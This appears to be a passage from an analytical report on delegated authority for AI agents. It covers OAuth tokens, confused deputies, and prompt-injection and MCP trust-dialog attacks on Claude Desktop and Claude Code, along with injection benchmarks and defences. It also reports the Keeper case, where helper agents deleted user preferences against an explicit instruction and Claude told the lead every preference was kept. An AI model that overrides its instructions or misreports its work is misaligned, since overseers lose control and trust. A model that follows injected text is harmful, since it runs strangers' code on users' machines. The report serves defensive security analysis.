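A service can apply different rules to an agent only if it can recognise one, which it can't do when the user and agent share a password. An OAuth token, used in place of the password, can identify both. In South's account, the token's "sub" claim, or named field, identifies the user who delegated, and its "act" claim identifies the agent acting for her. An application can also use OAuth's token exchange procedure to trade one token for another with narrower permissions.

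Suppose a user wants an agent to buy a kettle for no more than $40. She logs in at the shop and approves this. The shop's login service then issues a token to the agent's application. In simplified form, it could contain:

```
{
  "iss": "shop-login",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "shopping-agent-07" },
  "aud": "shop-orders",
  "scope": "purchase",
  "limit": { "currency": "USD", "max_total": 40, "max_orders": 1 },
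  "exp": 1791460800
}
```

The "iss" and "aud" claims identify the service that issued the token and the one that should accept it. The "exp" claim gives the expiry time, noon UTC on 8 October 2026, in seconds since the start of 1970. The "limit" claim is invented for this example, so the shop would have to define it and write software to enforce it. The login service signs the whole token, so the agent can't raise the limit without invalidating the signature.

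If the agent orders a kettle for $36, the shop checks the signature, the time and the price, and accepts. It refuses a kettle for $55, and it refuses a password change because "purchase" doesn't cover it. The shop also has to count the orders itself, because the token doesn't change when the agent uses it.

| | Shared password | Token naming user and agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who the shop thinks is acting | The user | The agent, for the user |
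| What the agent can do | Anything her account allows | Place one order of up to $40 before the deadline |
| How she can stop it | Change her password everywhere she uses it | Revoke this token |
| What the order log shows | The user bought a kettle | The agent bought it for her, under this grant |

An agent's authority is harder to revoke when it passes part of its task to other agents. South warns that some kinds of token let each agent create a narrower one for the next without contacting the original issuer, so cancelling the first token may not promptly stop the rest. Limiting the number of operations at least caps what the agents can do in the meantime.

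Agentic browsers mostly bypass this arrangement by using ordinary web pages. Under Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, they would sign their web requests. A shop could then tell which company's agent was visiting, but not what the user had authorised it to buy.

A token like this one lets the user, the vendor and the shop establish who placed the order and under which grant, but not whether she wanted what the agent bought. If hidden text on the product page told agents to choose a particular kettle, and the agent bought it for $39 although a better one cost $25, the order would still pass every check. The Agent Payments Protocol, from Google, partly addresses this problem by adding a signed record of the user's original instruction and another of the exact purchase. If she signs the second record herself, she has at least seen the kettle. But for tasks approved in advance, the agent can produce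 that record on her behalf when the purchase meets her conditions, and a poor kettle for $39 may meet all of them.

### Standing delegation

A user might tell an agent once to watch her calendar and book whatever travel she needs, leaving it to decide when to act as well as how. In the preprint *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026), an independent researcher, calls this standing delegation. He argues that the agent's possession of the user's credential is then poor evidence that she authorised a particular action. He proposes giving the agent its own credentials, which would cover less than hers and limit the kind of action, the time and the budget. Software outside the agent would enforce these limits. His experiments do not test this proposal.

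Time limits matter because authority can lapse without anyone cancelling it. Under the American Law Institute's rules, a representative's actual authority ends once he should conclude from the circumstances that the principal would no longer agree. Suppose a user has a client in Leeds and tells her agent to book a train there every Monday. She gives it a token that is valid for a year. In March the client announces that it has closed its Leeds office. A human assistant who read the announcement would stop booking, or at least ask. The agent may have read it too, in her e-mail, but the railway's server will accept its token until December.

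## Whose intention an agent's action carries out

A permission check can establish that the user's account is allowed to run a program, but not that she wanted the program to run. This hardly matters when she types a command herself, because she both has the permission and chose the command. An agent also acts with her permissions, but the text that leads it to a particular action may come from someone else. Programmers encountered this problem long before language models existed, and they call a program in this position a confused deputy.

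### Hardy's compiler

A confused deputy is a program that holds one party's authority and that another party can steer into using it for his own purpose. The term dates from 1988, when Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, told the story of a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers to many customers. It went wrong in these steps:

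1. Tymshare kept the compiler in a system directory. The same directory held a file of usage statistics, which the compiler updated, and the file with the customers' billing records.
2. So that the compiler could update the statistics, Hardy and his colleagues gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory. Customers had no such licence.
3. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and the compiler would write the output there.
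4. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave that name.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open the billing file. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence for the directory and agreed. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Every check passed, and Hardy couldn't find a faulty line of code. Restricting the compiler's writes to the customer's own directory would block legitimate uses. Blocking the billing file by name would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to add each new one to the list of blocked names. The code was correct until the compiler received its licence.

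Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". It had the customer's authority when he ran it and further authority from its licence, and it could not specify which it was using for a given file. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are tokens that each identify a resource and carry the right to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and each customer would give it another for his own output file. A customer who knew the billing file's name but had no capability for it could not pass it to the compiler as his output file.

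### An agent in the same position, and where the likeness fails

Semgrep, a company that makes security software, applies Hardy's story to AI agents in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) and recommends capabilities for them as well. For an agent that reads a calendar and can run commands, the parts correspond like this:

| | Hardy's compiler | An agent with a calendar and a shell |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the authority | The licence for the system directory | The user's account on her computer |
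| Who steers the program | A customer of Tymshare | Whoever wrote the calendar entry |
| What he supplies | The name of a file | Instructions in ordinary language |
| What he couldn't do alone | Overwrite the billing records | Run programs on her computer |

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy more narrowly, as a case where the agent is allowed to access a resource but the user who gave the order is not. In its example, an employee asks a company's agent to list everyone's salaries. The agent can read the personnel database for administrative work, so it answers, although the employee has no right to see the figures.

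The calendar case doesn't meet that definition, because the user may run whatever she likes on her own computer. The person who lacks permission is the writer of the calendar entry. The definition therefore omits third parties, as does the argument that equal permissions mean equal risk, since both compare only the agent and its user. Hardy's own description of the problem, a program that draws authority from one source and uses it on behalf of another, covers both the salary case and the calendar case.

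The comparison with the compiler fails because an agent's input is ordinary language. The customer typed his file name in a place reserved for file names, so the operating system could in principle have looked up whether he was allowed to write to that file. An agent gets the user's request and the calendar entry as a single text, with no reserved place for either.

Even with perfect labels on every passage, an agent would still have to work out whether the user would want a given instruction from a given person carried out, and no table of permissions contains the answer. A user who writes "answer the questions in Maria's email" wants the agent to act on Maria's words. A user who asks the agent to deal with their calendar wants it to act on at least some of what the entries contain. Capabilities would limit the damage, since an agent that held one only for the calendar couldn't build unknown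 code. But someone would still have to decide, from the user's words, which capabilities the task needs.

### The calendar entry that ran a program

LayerX published its test of this situation on 9 February 2026. Claude Desktop was connected to a tool for reading Google Calendar and to Desktop Commander, which can run any command under the user's account. The user asked Claude to "check my latest events in Google Calendar and then take care of it".

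One of the events, titled "Task Management", listed two steps, downloading a code repository to a folder and then building it. Claude read the event through the calendar tool, took the two steps to be the task, and called Desktop Commander to carry them out. If the repository's author had been hostile, he would have gained control of the user's account. LayerX had not hidden or disguised anything in the event, and no confirmation prompt appeared before the commands ran. The company argues that a human assistant would have understood the request to mean resolving conflicts between appointments.

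LayerX said the problem affected more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions. These figures are weak evidence of how many people could be attacked. The attack needs a user who has connected both a source that strangers can write to and a tool that runs commands, and LayerX doesn't say how many users have both. Geordie AI, another security company, points out that Claude Desktop can't run code when first installed.

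The company also gave the flaw 10 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of vulnerabilities. Roy Paz, LayerX's principal security researcher, told Infosecurity Magazine that he assigned the score himself. According to BeyondMachines, a security news site, the flaw has no number in the international catalogue of vulnerabilities. CVSS combines how easy an attack is with how much harm it can do. In version 3, a flaw can score 10 only if, among other things, the attack needs no action from anyone but the attacker. Here the user has to ask Claude to deal with her calendar. If that counts as user interaction, the score drops to 9.6, and if the required tools and settings also count as making the attack complex, it drops to 8.3.

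Paz can reply that a request like this one is ordinary use of the product, and even 8.3 is a high score. The score matters less than it seems, though, because the two companies disagree about whether there is a vulnerability to score.

### What each side's argument proves

Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar* gives Anthropic's fullest explanation of why the attack lay outside its threat model. A spokesperson wrote that users control which servers they enable and what those servers may do, and that these choices, together with the protections already on users' computers, set the security boundary. The company did not dispute the facts, according to CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026), and its spokesperson added that all language models are susceptible to prompt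 injection.

LayerX's demonstration shows that a stranger who can add an entry to someone's calendar can, given the right tools and settings, run code on her computer without deceiving her. It doesn't establish how often the attack works, because LayerX calls it reliable but doesn't report the number of runs. The demonstration alone also doesn't show that Anthropic, rather than the user or her employer, should have prevented the attack.

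If Anthropic's reply is right about the settings, the user contributed to the attack, because it fails unless she has installed both tools and let them run without asking her. This is compatible with LayerX's statement that no prompt appeared, since she could have switched the prompts off weeks before. But the reply doesn't show that the commands were hers in any sense except that she permitted them. If the writer of the entry had named a different repository, Claude would have built a different program in response to the same request from the same user with the same configuration. She had decided which tools were available and that something should be done about her calendar, but the writer of the entry chose the program.

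So the two arguments conflict less than the companies made it sound. Both can be right, because one is about what she exposed and the other is about who could exploit it.

Experts quoted by CSO Online disagreed on the separate question of whether Anthropic could reasonably have built the product differently. Roy Ben Alta, who runs an AI company, said that agents exist to chain actions together and that the remedy lies in how businesses deploy them. Rock Lambros, who heads a security firm, said that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code and then shipped the desktop extensions without one. Paz said he had also tested Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, and that all three ask permission before going beyond the user's explicit instruction, which would make Claude's behaviour a design choice. However, Comet can't be very reliable about asking, since Brave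 used a Reddit page to get it to leak a user's email.

Paz takes a more moderate view of blame than his score suggests. He told Infosecurity Magazine that AI needs a "shared responsibility" model that makes clear who must secure each layer. Cloud computing companies already use the phrase to mean that the provider secures its machines and the customer secures her own settings. For agents, the user could be responsible for which tools she connects, and the vendor for what its application does when text from a calendar leads to a command, which only the vendor can change. Steven Eric Fisher, a former head of cybersecurity at Walmart, doubts that any vendor can do this well alone, because without a common standard each would be patching one case after another.

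### How often agents follow injected instructions

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 leading models by planting hostile text. The 41 scenarios covered coding, tool calls and operating a computer. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, and every model failed sometimes. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

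An attacker on the internet can usually try more than once, so recent tests also measure what happens after several attempts. The figures below come from Anthropic's system cards, which describe the company's tests of new models. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, and The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reported the rest.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacker succeeds |
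|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Restricted coding environment, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same | 15 | 2.0% |
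| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | The same | 15 | 20.0% |

The security firm Gray Swan has a benchmark of 1,130 distinct attacks in 28 scenarios. It also runs a recurring competition with the UK AI Security Institute and the large developers, in which participants try to get models to leak private data, destroy files or make payments. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the competition took place in April, June, July and August of 2026.

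If attempts were independent, an attacker with a chance p on each would succeed at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For Opus 5 this gives 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3%, slightly more than the measured 2%. The gap grows with more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% for that older model after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, while the formula predicts 38% after 10 and 99% after 100. Repeated attempts still help an attacker a great deal, but less than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are easy to exploit and others resist nearly every attack.

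Agents encounter the most text from strangers when they browse the web. In that setting, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without extra safeguards and in none of 129 scenarios with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports the second result. The safeguards are software that looks for injected instructions in what Claude reads and a separate model that reviews risky actions before they happen.

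Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% (at 95% confidence). They aren't a random sample, because attackers look for whatever the testers left out. Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that a firm working for Anthropic recorded no successes in 720 runs against Claude Code's automatic mode, and that a lone researcher then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts.

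OpenAI's results are similarly uneven. The company reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of injections typed directly to it but 97.13% of those that arrived in outside content (Cross, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, 2026). Those are failure rates of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 35, and the second is the relevant one for an agent. OpenAI also trains a model, GPT-Red, to carry out such attacks. *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-Red found a working attack against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human attackers succeeded in only a small share. Competitions among people may therefore understate what an automated attacker can do.

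A large number of recorded attacks isn't necessarily reassuring, since many can be the same attack repeated. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more of these attacks left agents easier to hijack.

Anthropic's models, at least, have nonetheless clearly become more resistant to injection since 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, shows that model matching or beating Opus 5 on every injection test it reports. The company has since released the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported in November. A single-attempt rate of 0.2% is 1 in 500, which falls between the rates of the two imaginary readers compared earlier, who acted on 1 hostile document in 100 and 1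 in 10,000. Skilled people wrote the test attacks, so an ordinary hostile document should succeed less often, though that is a guess. The security company PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach*, its own benchmark of office tasks, to have successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

### Tying actions to the user's request

Training lowers the chance that a model follows injected text. Other defences are designed to limit the effects when a model follows it anyway.

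Google's CaMeL is the best-known example. Broadly, one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan from it. Another model reads the outside text but can't call any tools. Ordinary software then carries out the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from. Suppose a user asks the agent to send the minutes of Tuesday's meeting to the accountant. The plan is to find the minutes, look up the accountant's address and send the email. If the minutes contain an order to delete the user's files, the order has no effect because the plan has no step that deletes anything. A hostile document could still supply a false address for the accountant, so the software also has to check where the address came from. Educated Guesswork calls the work interesting but not a complete defence.

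A system that writes its plan before it has read anything is less flexible. It can't plan for "take care of it", because the details of what "it" involves are in the calendar entry. The system must ask the user, give up, or let the entry shape the plan, and in the last case the writer of the entry is back in control. Somebody also has to write rules for each tool about which data may go where.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) works more like Hardy's capabilities. Software the user trusts turns her authorisation into a grant that lists a purpose, the permitted operations, the places data may go and how often the agent may pass work on to others. Each later step can receive a narrower grant but never a wider one. This stops an injected instruction from adding powers, but it can't stop the misuse of a power the task needs. The paper proves a version of this limit, showing that a monitor that ignores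 the content and amount of data can't prevent a leak to an outside address the agent is allowed to use. For example, an agent that may email a client can put another client's prices in the email.

Udo Schneider of the security company Trend Micro offers a cruder rule in The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth*. An agent should use only two of four abilities at a time: communicating with the outside, reading sensitive data, processing untrusted content and storing things long-term. LayerX's agent already combined three, since it read an untrusted entry, had access to the user's files and downloaded code from the internet. Schneider says agents often use all four because that makes them more powerful. According to The Decoder, LayerX's researchers likewise understood Anthropic's refusal as a decision to keep Claude free to combine tools.

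### The comparison with phishing

People fall for fraudulent messages too. Employers still let their staff read email, although every large company has someone who will click on a bad link. The argument is that if an agent is fooled no more often than the person it reads for, its vulnerability to injected text is no special reason to distrust it.

This is a sound argument about risk if its condition holds, but we can't assume that people would do better than agents. A fair comparison is hard to make because phishing tests commonly count clicks, which are often harmless by themselves, while injection tests count harmful actions that the agent carried out. The attacker in an injection test can also try repeatedly against the same model, whereas an employee gets one message and may warn her colleagues.

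When many people use the same agent, a few attacks can account for most of the harm, even if the average number of victims stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of a company's 1,000 employees has a 2% chance of falling for a given fraudulent message. If the message goes to everyone, about 20 people fall for it. Now suppose that all 1,000 use the same agent, and that 2% of hostile messages work on it. The average is still 20 victims per message, but in the extreme case, where a message that works once works every time, 98 out of 100 messages have no victims and the other two have 1,000 each. Real agents vary more than this from one run to the next. Still, attack strategies found in the competition with 464 participants carried over to 21 of the 41 scenarios and to several families of models.

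Eric Rescorla, who writes Educated Guesswork, observes that a flaw giving an attacker control of someone's browser is too valuable to use for a fraud as small as buying himself an iPad. If prompt injections became easy and cheap, they would be worth using for such small frauds.

The phishing comparison does not help settle whose intention an agent's action carries out. An employee who pays a forged invoice has carried out the forger's plan, and it would be odd to say her employer wanted the payment because she had permission to make it.

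### Two hotel bookings

Rescorla gives a case in which the agent makes almost no difference. A user on a hotel's own website tells her agent to find the cheapest room. The hotel would prefer to sell her a suite, so it plants text on the page claiming that she has changed her mind and wants a big room. It could also have deceived a human visitor, by saying that the cheap rooms were gone or lying about the rates, and web browsers have no defence against a site that lies about its own rooms.

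This seems right as long as the user sees the price before she pays. A human visitor who believes only suites remain can still decide that $400 is too much and go elsewhere. If an agent books on its own, the user doesn't get to make that decision.

A user may go to a booking site that lists many hotels with different owners, who each supply their own pictures and descriptions. An owner can exaggerate the charm of his rooms, but a human customer knows that he wrote the listing and compares it with the others. If an agent does the booking, he can plant an instruction to choose his hotel, possibly inside a photograph, where people would see only a little noise. This gives him influence over how the agent treats his competitors' listings, which he never had over the human customer. It can happen even if the booking site and every other owner are honest.

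The two bookings involve the same user, request and permissions. They differ in whether the person who wrote the text could have got the same result without the agent, and determining that requires looking at each case.

### Errors without an attacker

An agent can also depart from its user's wishes when nobody is trying to mislead it. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company says this and the other incidents it describes had minimal impact.

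A dispute in November 2026 involved Keeper, a matchmaking company that had used Claude to work on software that predicts whom its members will find attractive. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026), the company's machine-learning lead said on 20 October to keep every preference about looks that members had listed, unless doing so hurt accuracy. Claude agreed and passed parts of the work to helper agents. Within about an hour, one of them had labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and set it aside, and another soon added skin tone.

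Two days later Claude told an engineer that the skin-tone preferences would stay. A reviewing agent then recommended leaving the decision to a human, but the agent repairing the code deleted the preferences anyway. By Keeper's count, about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. The code discarded a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone, so a member who had asked for light skin and blue eyes lost the preference for blue eyes too.

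This is Keeper's own account, and its chief executive, Jake Kozloski, calls what happened sabotage. He had asked a rival model, Google's Gemini 4 Neon, to check the code for sabotage by Claude, which was a leading question. Neon also summarised the records he published. Anthropic rejects the wider claims that Claude secretly spoils its users' work. The events would fit misplaced caution by one helper agent at least as well as a plan. Either way, the deletion was the opposite of what the lead had asked for.

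No outsider had written any of the text involved. A helper agent's label became a rule for later agents, and on 20 November a different agent applied it to a new task. This works much like an injection, since words from one source took on the authority of another, but a defence that separates outside text from the company's own would have let those words through. Claude's messages would not have alerted anyone either. It reported the deletion as part of fixing "two real problems", and four weeks later it drafted a reply telling the lead that every preference was in.

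## Installing a tool as consent to what it does

Even when an agent's action carries out a stranger's plan, the user may have accepted that risk by installing the agent's tools. Anthropic relied on this in its reply to LayerX's calendar attack, when it pointed out that users choose their own tools and settings. In full, the argument treats an agent's tools like any other third-party software:

1. The user chose to install the tool, or to trust the folder that contained it.
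2. The vendor told her what it could do, or she could have found out.
3. Someone who freely accepts a thing on those terms accepts what it goes on to do.
4. Therefore, what the tool does is her own doing.

Much of this is sensible. If a photo editor crashes and loses an afternoon's work, nobody blames the maker of the user's operating system for letting her install it, even though she hadn't read the editor's code. Respecting people's choices also means letting them take risks that others would avoid.

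The problem is premise 2, because being told something is different from being able to find it out. A driver who leaves her keys in the car could have foreseen a theft, and people may call her careless, but she hasn't agreed to it. Similarly, if a user wasn't told what a tool does but could have found out, the argument can show at most that she was careless.

### What makes consent informed

Medical ethics has the most developed account of consent, because surgery on someone who hasn't agreed to it is an assault. Four conditions matter here. The doctor must disclose what he will do and its main risks, and the patient must understand it. Nobody may force or manipulate her into agreeing. She must also consent to the specific operation, not to whatever the surgeon thinks best. European data protection law similarly requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous".

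The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *Some limits of informed consent* (2003), adds that people consent to an act under a description. An act has many true descriptions, and agreeing to it under one doesn't mean agreeing to it under the others. Suppose a patient agrees to "a blood test", and the laboratory tests her sample for HIV. The test was both a blood test and an HIV test, but she agreed to it only as a blood test.

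Without some limit, this point would invalidate all consent, since no description covers everything. O'Neill accepts that completely specific consent is an illusion. She thinks asking for consent is meant to ensure that nobody deceives or coerces patients, who should also be able to get more information and change their minds. A software vendor therefore doesn't have to describe every file a tool might open, but its description must include anything that would have changed the user's answer.

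### What Claude Code's trust dialog disclosed

Claude Code shows its trust dialog the first time a programmer opens a folder. Besides source code, the folder may contain settings for Claude Code, including a `.mcp.json` file that lists MCP servers to start. In *TrustFall*, a report published by the security company Adversa AI in May 2026, Utevsky compared the dialog's wording before and after version 2.1.

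The old dialog included a warning that `.mcp.json` could execute code. It let users trust everything, trust the folder but leave its MCP servers off, or refuse. The new one reads, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and states that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". It doesn't mention MCP servers, and users can no longer trust the folder while leaving them off. "Yes, I trust this folder" is preselected, so pressing Enter accepts.

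To show what accepting could allow, Utevsky used a repository containing two short settings files. One defined an MCP server called "linter", the usual name for a program that checks code for mistakes, but its start command downloaded and ran a program from the attacker. The other file approved the server on the user's behalf. Once she pressed Enter, the server started with all her account's permissions, so it could read her login keys and other projects. Claude Code then opened as usual, with no sign that anything else was running.

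The model played no part in this, because the server started before Claude had read anything. The user could have suffered the same damage by running a malicious repository's build herself. But people also start an agent in an unfamiliar repository to learn what it contains, and here starting the agent is enough to run a stranger's program.

According to Utevsky, Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model. Anthropic regards accepting the dialog as consent to the project's whole configuration, so a server that starts afterwards does not cross a security boundary. Utevsky accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but argues that users who press Enter are not making an informed decision.

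Anthropic's best evidence of disclosure is the word "execute". A programmer knows that a file she executes can do anything her account can. But the sentence is about what Claude Code will do with files "here", and most readers would take it to mean that Claude may run the project's code while working on it. They wouldn't learn that the project could immediately start a program with access to files far outside the folder. Pressing Enter let Claude work on the project and also let the project run an unknown program as the user, but the user was asked only about the first.

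She was still free to refuse, since nobody forced her to use Claude Code in that folder. Removing the middle choice made her consent less specific, because she could no longer accept Claude's help without also accepting the project's servers. She could also have read the two settings files beforehand and seen a command that downloads and runs something. That is a good reason to refuse, even though the files didn't contain the program itself. Premise 2 therefore holds in its weaker form for a careful expert.

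Anthropic gives a clearer warning about a different setting. If a project is set to switch on a mode in which Claude uses its built-in tools without asking, a separate red dialog appears, with "No, exit" preselected. Utevsky considers the MCP settings more dangerous, because a server can act without the model deciding anything. Anthropic replied that the two settings work on different surfaces, and that an extra defence on one doesn't mean a boundary is missing on the other. This may explain the difference in security terms, but the user still learns no more about what she is accepting.

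Utevsky tested three other coding agents. All of them started a project's servers once the user trusted the folder, and all preselected acceptance.

| Coding agent | Does the dialog mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name |

Gemini CLI's dialog is the most informative, but the attacker chooses the server's name, and "linter" sounds harmless, so the command would reveal more. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed a stricter rule for applications that install a local server with one click, and the MCP project adopted it. The application must show the exact command in full, warn that it may be dangerous, and wait for approval. A user opening a folder needs the same information, even though that isn't one-click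 installation.

In documentation from November 2026, Anthropic describes a separate approval prompt for a project's MCP servers in interactive sessions. Such a prompt is the right way to get consent, provided that the project's own files can't approve the servers in advance, which Utevsky's second file did in version 2.1.129. Automated runs can't show a prompt, so they load the servers without approval.

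Some teams run Claude Code automatically on changes that outsiders propose to their code. When Utevsky tested this, the trust dialog never appeared, and the server sent a planted secret to an outside address. Only the people who set up the automation had agreed to anything, perhaps months earlier and without knowing who would submit code.

### Code that ran before the user agreed

Anthropic treated a similar attack as a vulnerability when a project's MCP servers could start before the user had answered the dialog. The security company Check Point reported the flaw, CVE-2025-59536, and Anthropic fixed it in October 2025 by making the servers wait for the answer.

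Nizry, in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, describes other ways to get past the dialog, which he found for the software company Sonar. Claude Code used to run `git status`, which lists changed files, before asking the user to trust the folder. Git can run a helper program named in the project's own settings, so a malicious project could make it run any program. Anthropic stopped running that command before the dialog. Nizry then got the same result from `git log`, which Claude Code still ran that early, by setting it to check signatures with a program of his choice. Some of Claude Code's own project settings could also run commands before the dialog. Anthropic had patched all of these by mid-December 2025.

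The attacker's program, its permissions and the damage could be identical in CVE-2025-59536 and TrustFall, but the TrustFall user had pressed Enter. Anthropic's distinction makes sense as a rule for engineers, because a suspicious user can protect herself in TrustFall by answering "no", while in the earlier case she had no chance to refuse. But if she thinks the question is about Claude's work on the code, her "yes" gives the vendor little evidence of whether she would allow an unknown server to run.

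### One answer for every later branch

A user's consent can also be applied to files added long after she gave it. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) describes a programmer who maintains an open-source project and trusts its folder in Claude Code. Months later, a stranger offers a fix as a separate version of the code, called a branch. She switches to the branch so that Claude can review it. The branch contains a new `.mcp.json`, and when she opens Claude Code, the file's command runs before she types anything.

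She had truthfully confirmed in the dialog that this was a project she created or trusted. Her answer later allowed a stranger's program to run, although the stranger's branch did not exist when she answered.

Anthropic told Immersive Labs that this was working as designed, because trusting a folder covers whatever the user later checks out into it, including other branches. The company called this "the same model used by VS Code's own Workspace Trust", a feature of Microsoft's code editor. Immersive Labs agrees that VS Code doesn't prompt the user again either, but objects that opening an agent can run what the project specifies, whereas opening a file in an editor doesn't run it.

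The comparison does show that Anthropic followed a familiar convention. If programmers know that trusting a folder covers every future branch, the dialog needn't spell it out. But those who learned the convention from an editor may not expect a new program to start when they open a branch to review it. VS Code also offers a restricted mode, with tasks and debugging turned off, to people who don't trust a folder.

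The security company Immersive Labs saw no approval prompt for the new server, although Anthropic's documentation from November describes one. Immersive Labs proposes that Claude Code store a fingerprint of each settings file when the user trusts the folder, and ask again if any of them changes. It concedes that some people would click through the new question, but the maintainer would at least have learned that the branch changed what Claude Code would run.

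### The dispute over how MCP starts programs

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in April 2026, describes what the company considers a critical flaw in MCP itself. To start a local server, an application passes a command to MCP's official developer kit, which runs it. OX Security points out that the kit doesn't check whether the command starts an MCP server. If the command deletes files instead, the application gets an error message, but only after the files are gone.

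The company ran commands on six live platforms through this route and says that up to 200,000 servers are vulnerable. It also cites more than 150 million downloads, but that figure is a poor guide to the number of possible victims because it includes copies that only ever run a fixed, harmless command.

OX Security asked Anthropic to make developers either list the permitted commands in advance or switch on a setting marked as unsafe. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, "expected" is the only word Anthropic has put on record. OX Security says Anthropic also explained that the design is a secure default and that developers must check their own inputs.

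Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states the opposing view most clearly. It says a malicious local server can already run any code "by virtue of being run", so the developer kit doesn't protect an application from a server the application has started.

This is a good answer if someone knowingly installed the server, but in OX Security's examples somebody else chose the command. OX Security found more than 900 publicly accessible copies of LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications. Visitors without an account could run commands on the operator's machine. In the code editor Windsurf, hostile text from a website led the agent to add a server to the user's settings, and the server started without further action from the user. Premise 1 of the consent argument is false in both cases, because the machine's owner never chose the program.

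This doesn't prove the flaw is in MCP. All the vulnerabilities OX Security lists are in products built with the developer kit, and any function for starting programs is dangerous if strangers can choose the program. A list of permitted commands might not have helped much either. Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, had such a list, and OX Security got around it by hiding a forbidden command inside a permitted one. The setting marked as unsafe would not have blocked anything, but a developer who had to type `allow_unsafe_command_execution=True` would have known she was allowing unsafe commands to run.

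### Agreeing to two tools separately

Suppose a user connects a calendar reader and a tool that runs commands. She reads an accurate description of each, understands both, and freely agrees. All four conditions seem to be met for each tool, yet she may never have considered that anyone who can send her an invitation might now be able to run programs on her computer. This was possible in LayerX's test, and neither tool's description mentioned the risk.

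The makers of the tools can't be expected to disclose this, because the maker of the calendar reader doesn't know what else she has installed. Nobody would read a warning for every combination either. With n tools, there are n(n − 1) ways for the output of one to reach another, so ten tools would require 90 warnings.

Medicine has the same problem when two doctors each prescribe a drug that is safe by itself. The patient may have given informed consent to both, but the pharmacist sees both prescriptions and can warn her that they interact. An agent's vendor is in the pharmacist's position because its application combines the lists of tools. The vendor wouldn't need to give 90 warnings, since in the most dangerous combinations one tool brings in text from strangers and another can do damage. One warning when the user first connects both kinds of tool would cover most of these combinations.

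A user who installs an agent agrees in general to let it combine tools, since, as a vendor might point out, agents exist to do that and everyone who installs one knows it. But she hasn't agreed to let it take orders from anyone who writes to her, just as an employer who asks his assistant to handle the post hasn't agreed to let the assistant take orders from anyone who sends a letter.

Users may find this risk hard to see because they tend to judge tools one at a time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that 98.1% of survey respondents were more comfortable granting read-only permissions than other kinds. This is reasonable for ordinary software, since a program that only reads can't delete anything. But a read-only tool can also let an attacker's instructions reach an agent, and LayerX's attack began with such a tool.

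### Tools that change after installation

A tool can also change after the user agrees to it. Anthropic's extensions can change through automatic updates, and an MCP server can change even faster. According to Anthropic's documentation, a connected server may change the tools it offers at any time, and Claude Code fetches the new list during the session. A calendar server could therefore offer a tool for sending email that it didn't have an hour earlier.

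Automatic updates are usually in the user's interest, because they deliver security fixes that she would otherwise miss. When she accepts them, she is trusting the maker as well as the current program. With a calendar reader, that trust covers repairs and improvements, but not a new owner who has the program send her appointments to advertisers, because the description she agreed to is no longer accurate.

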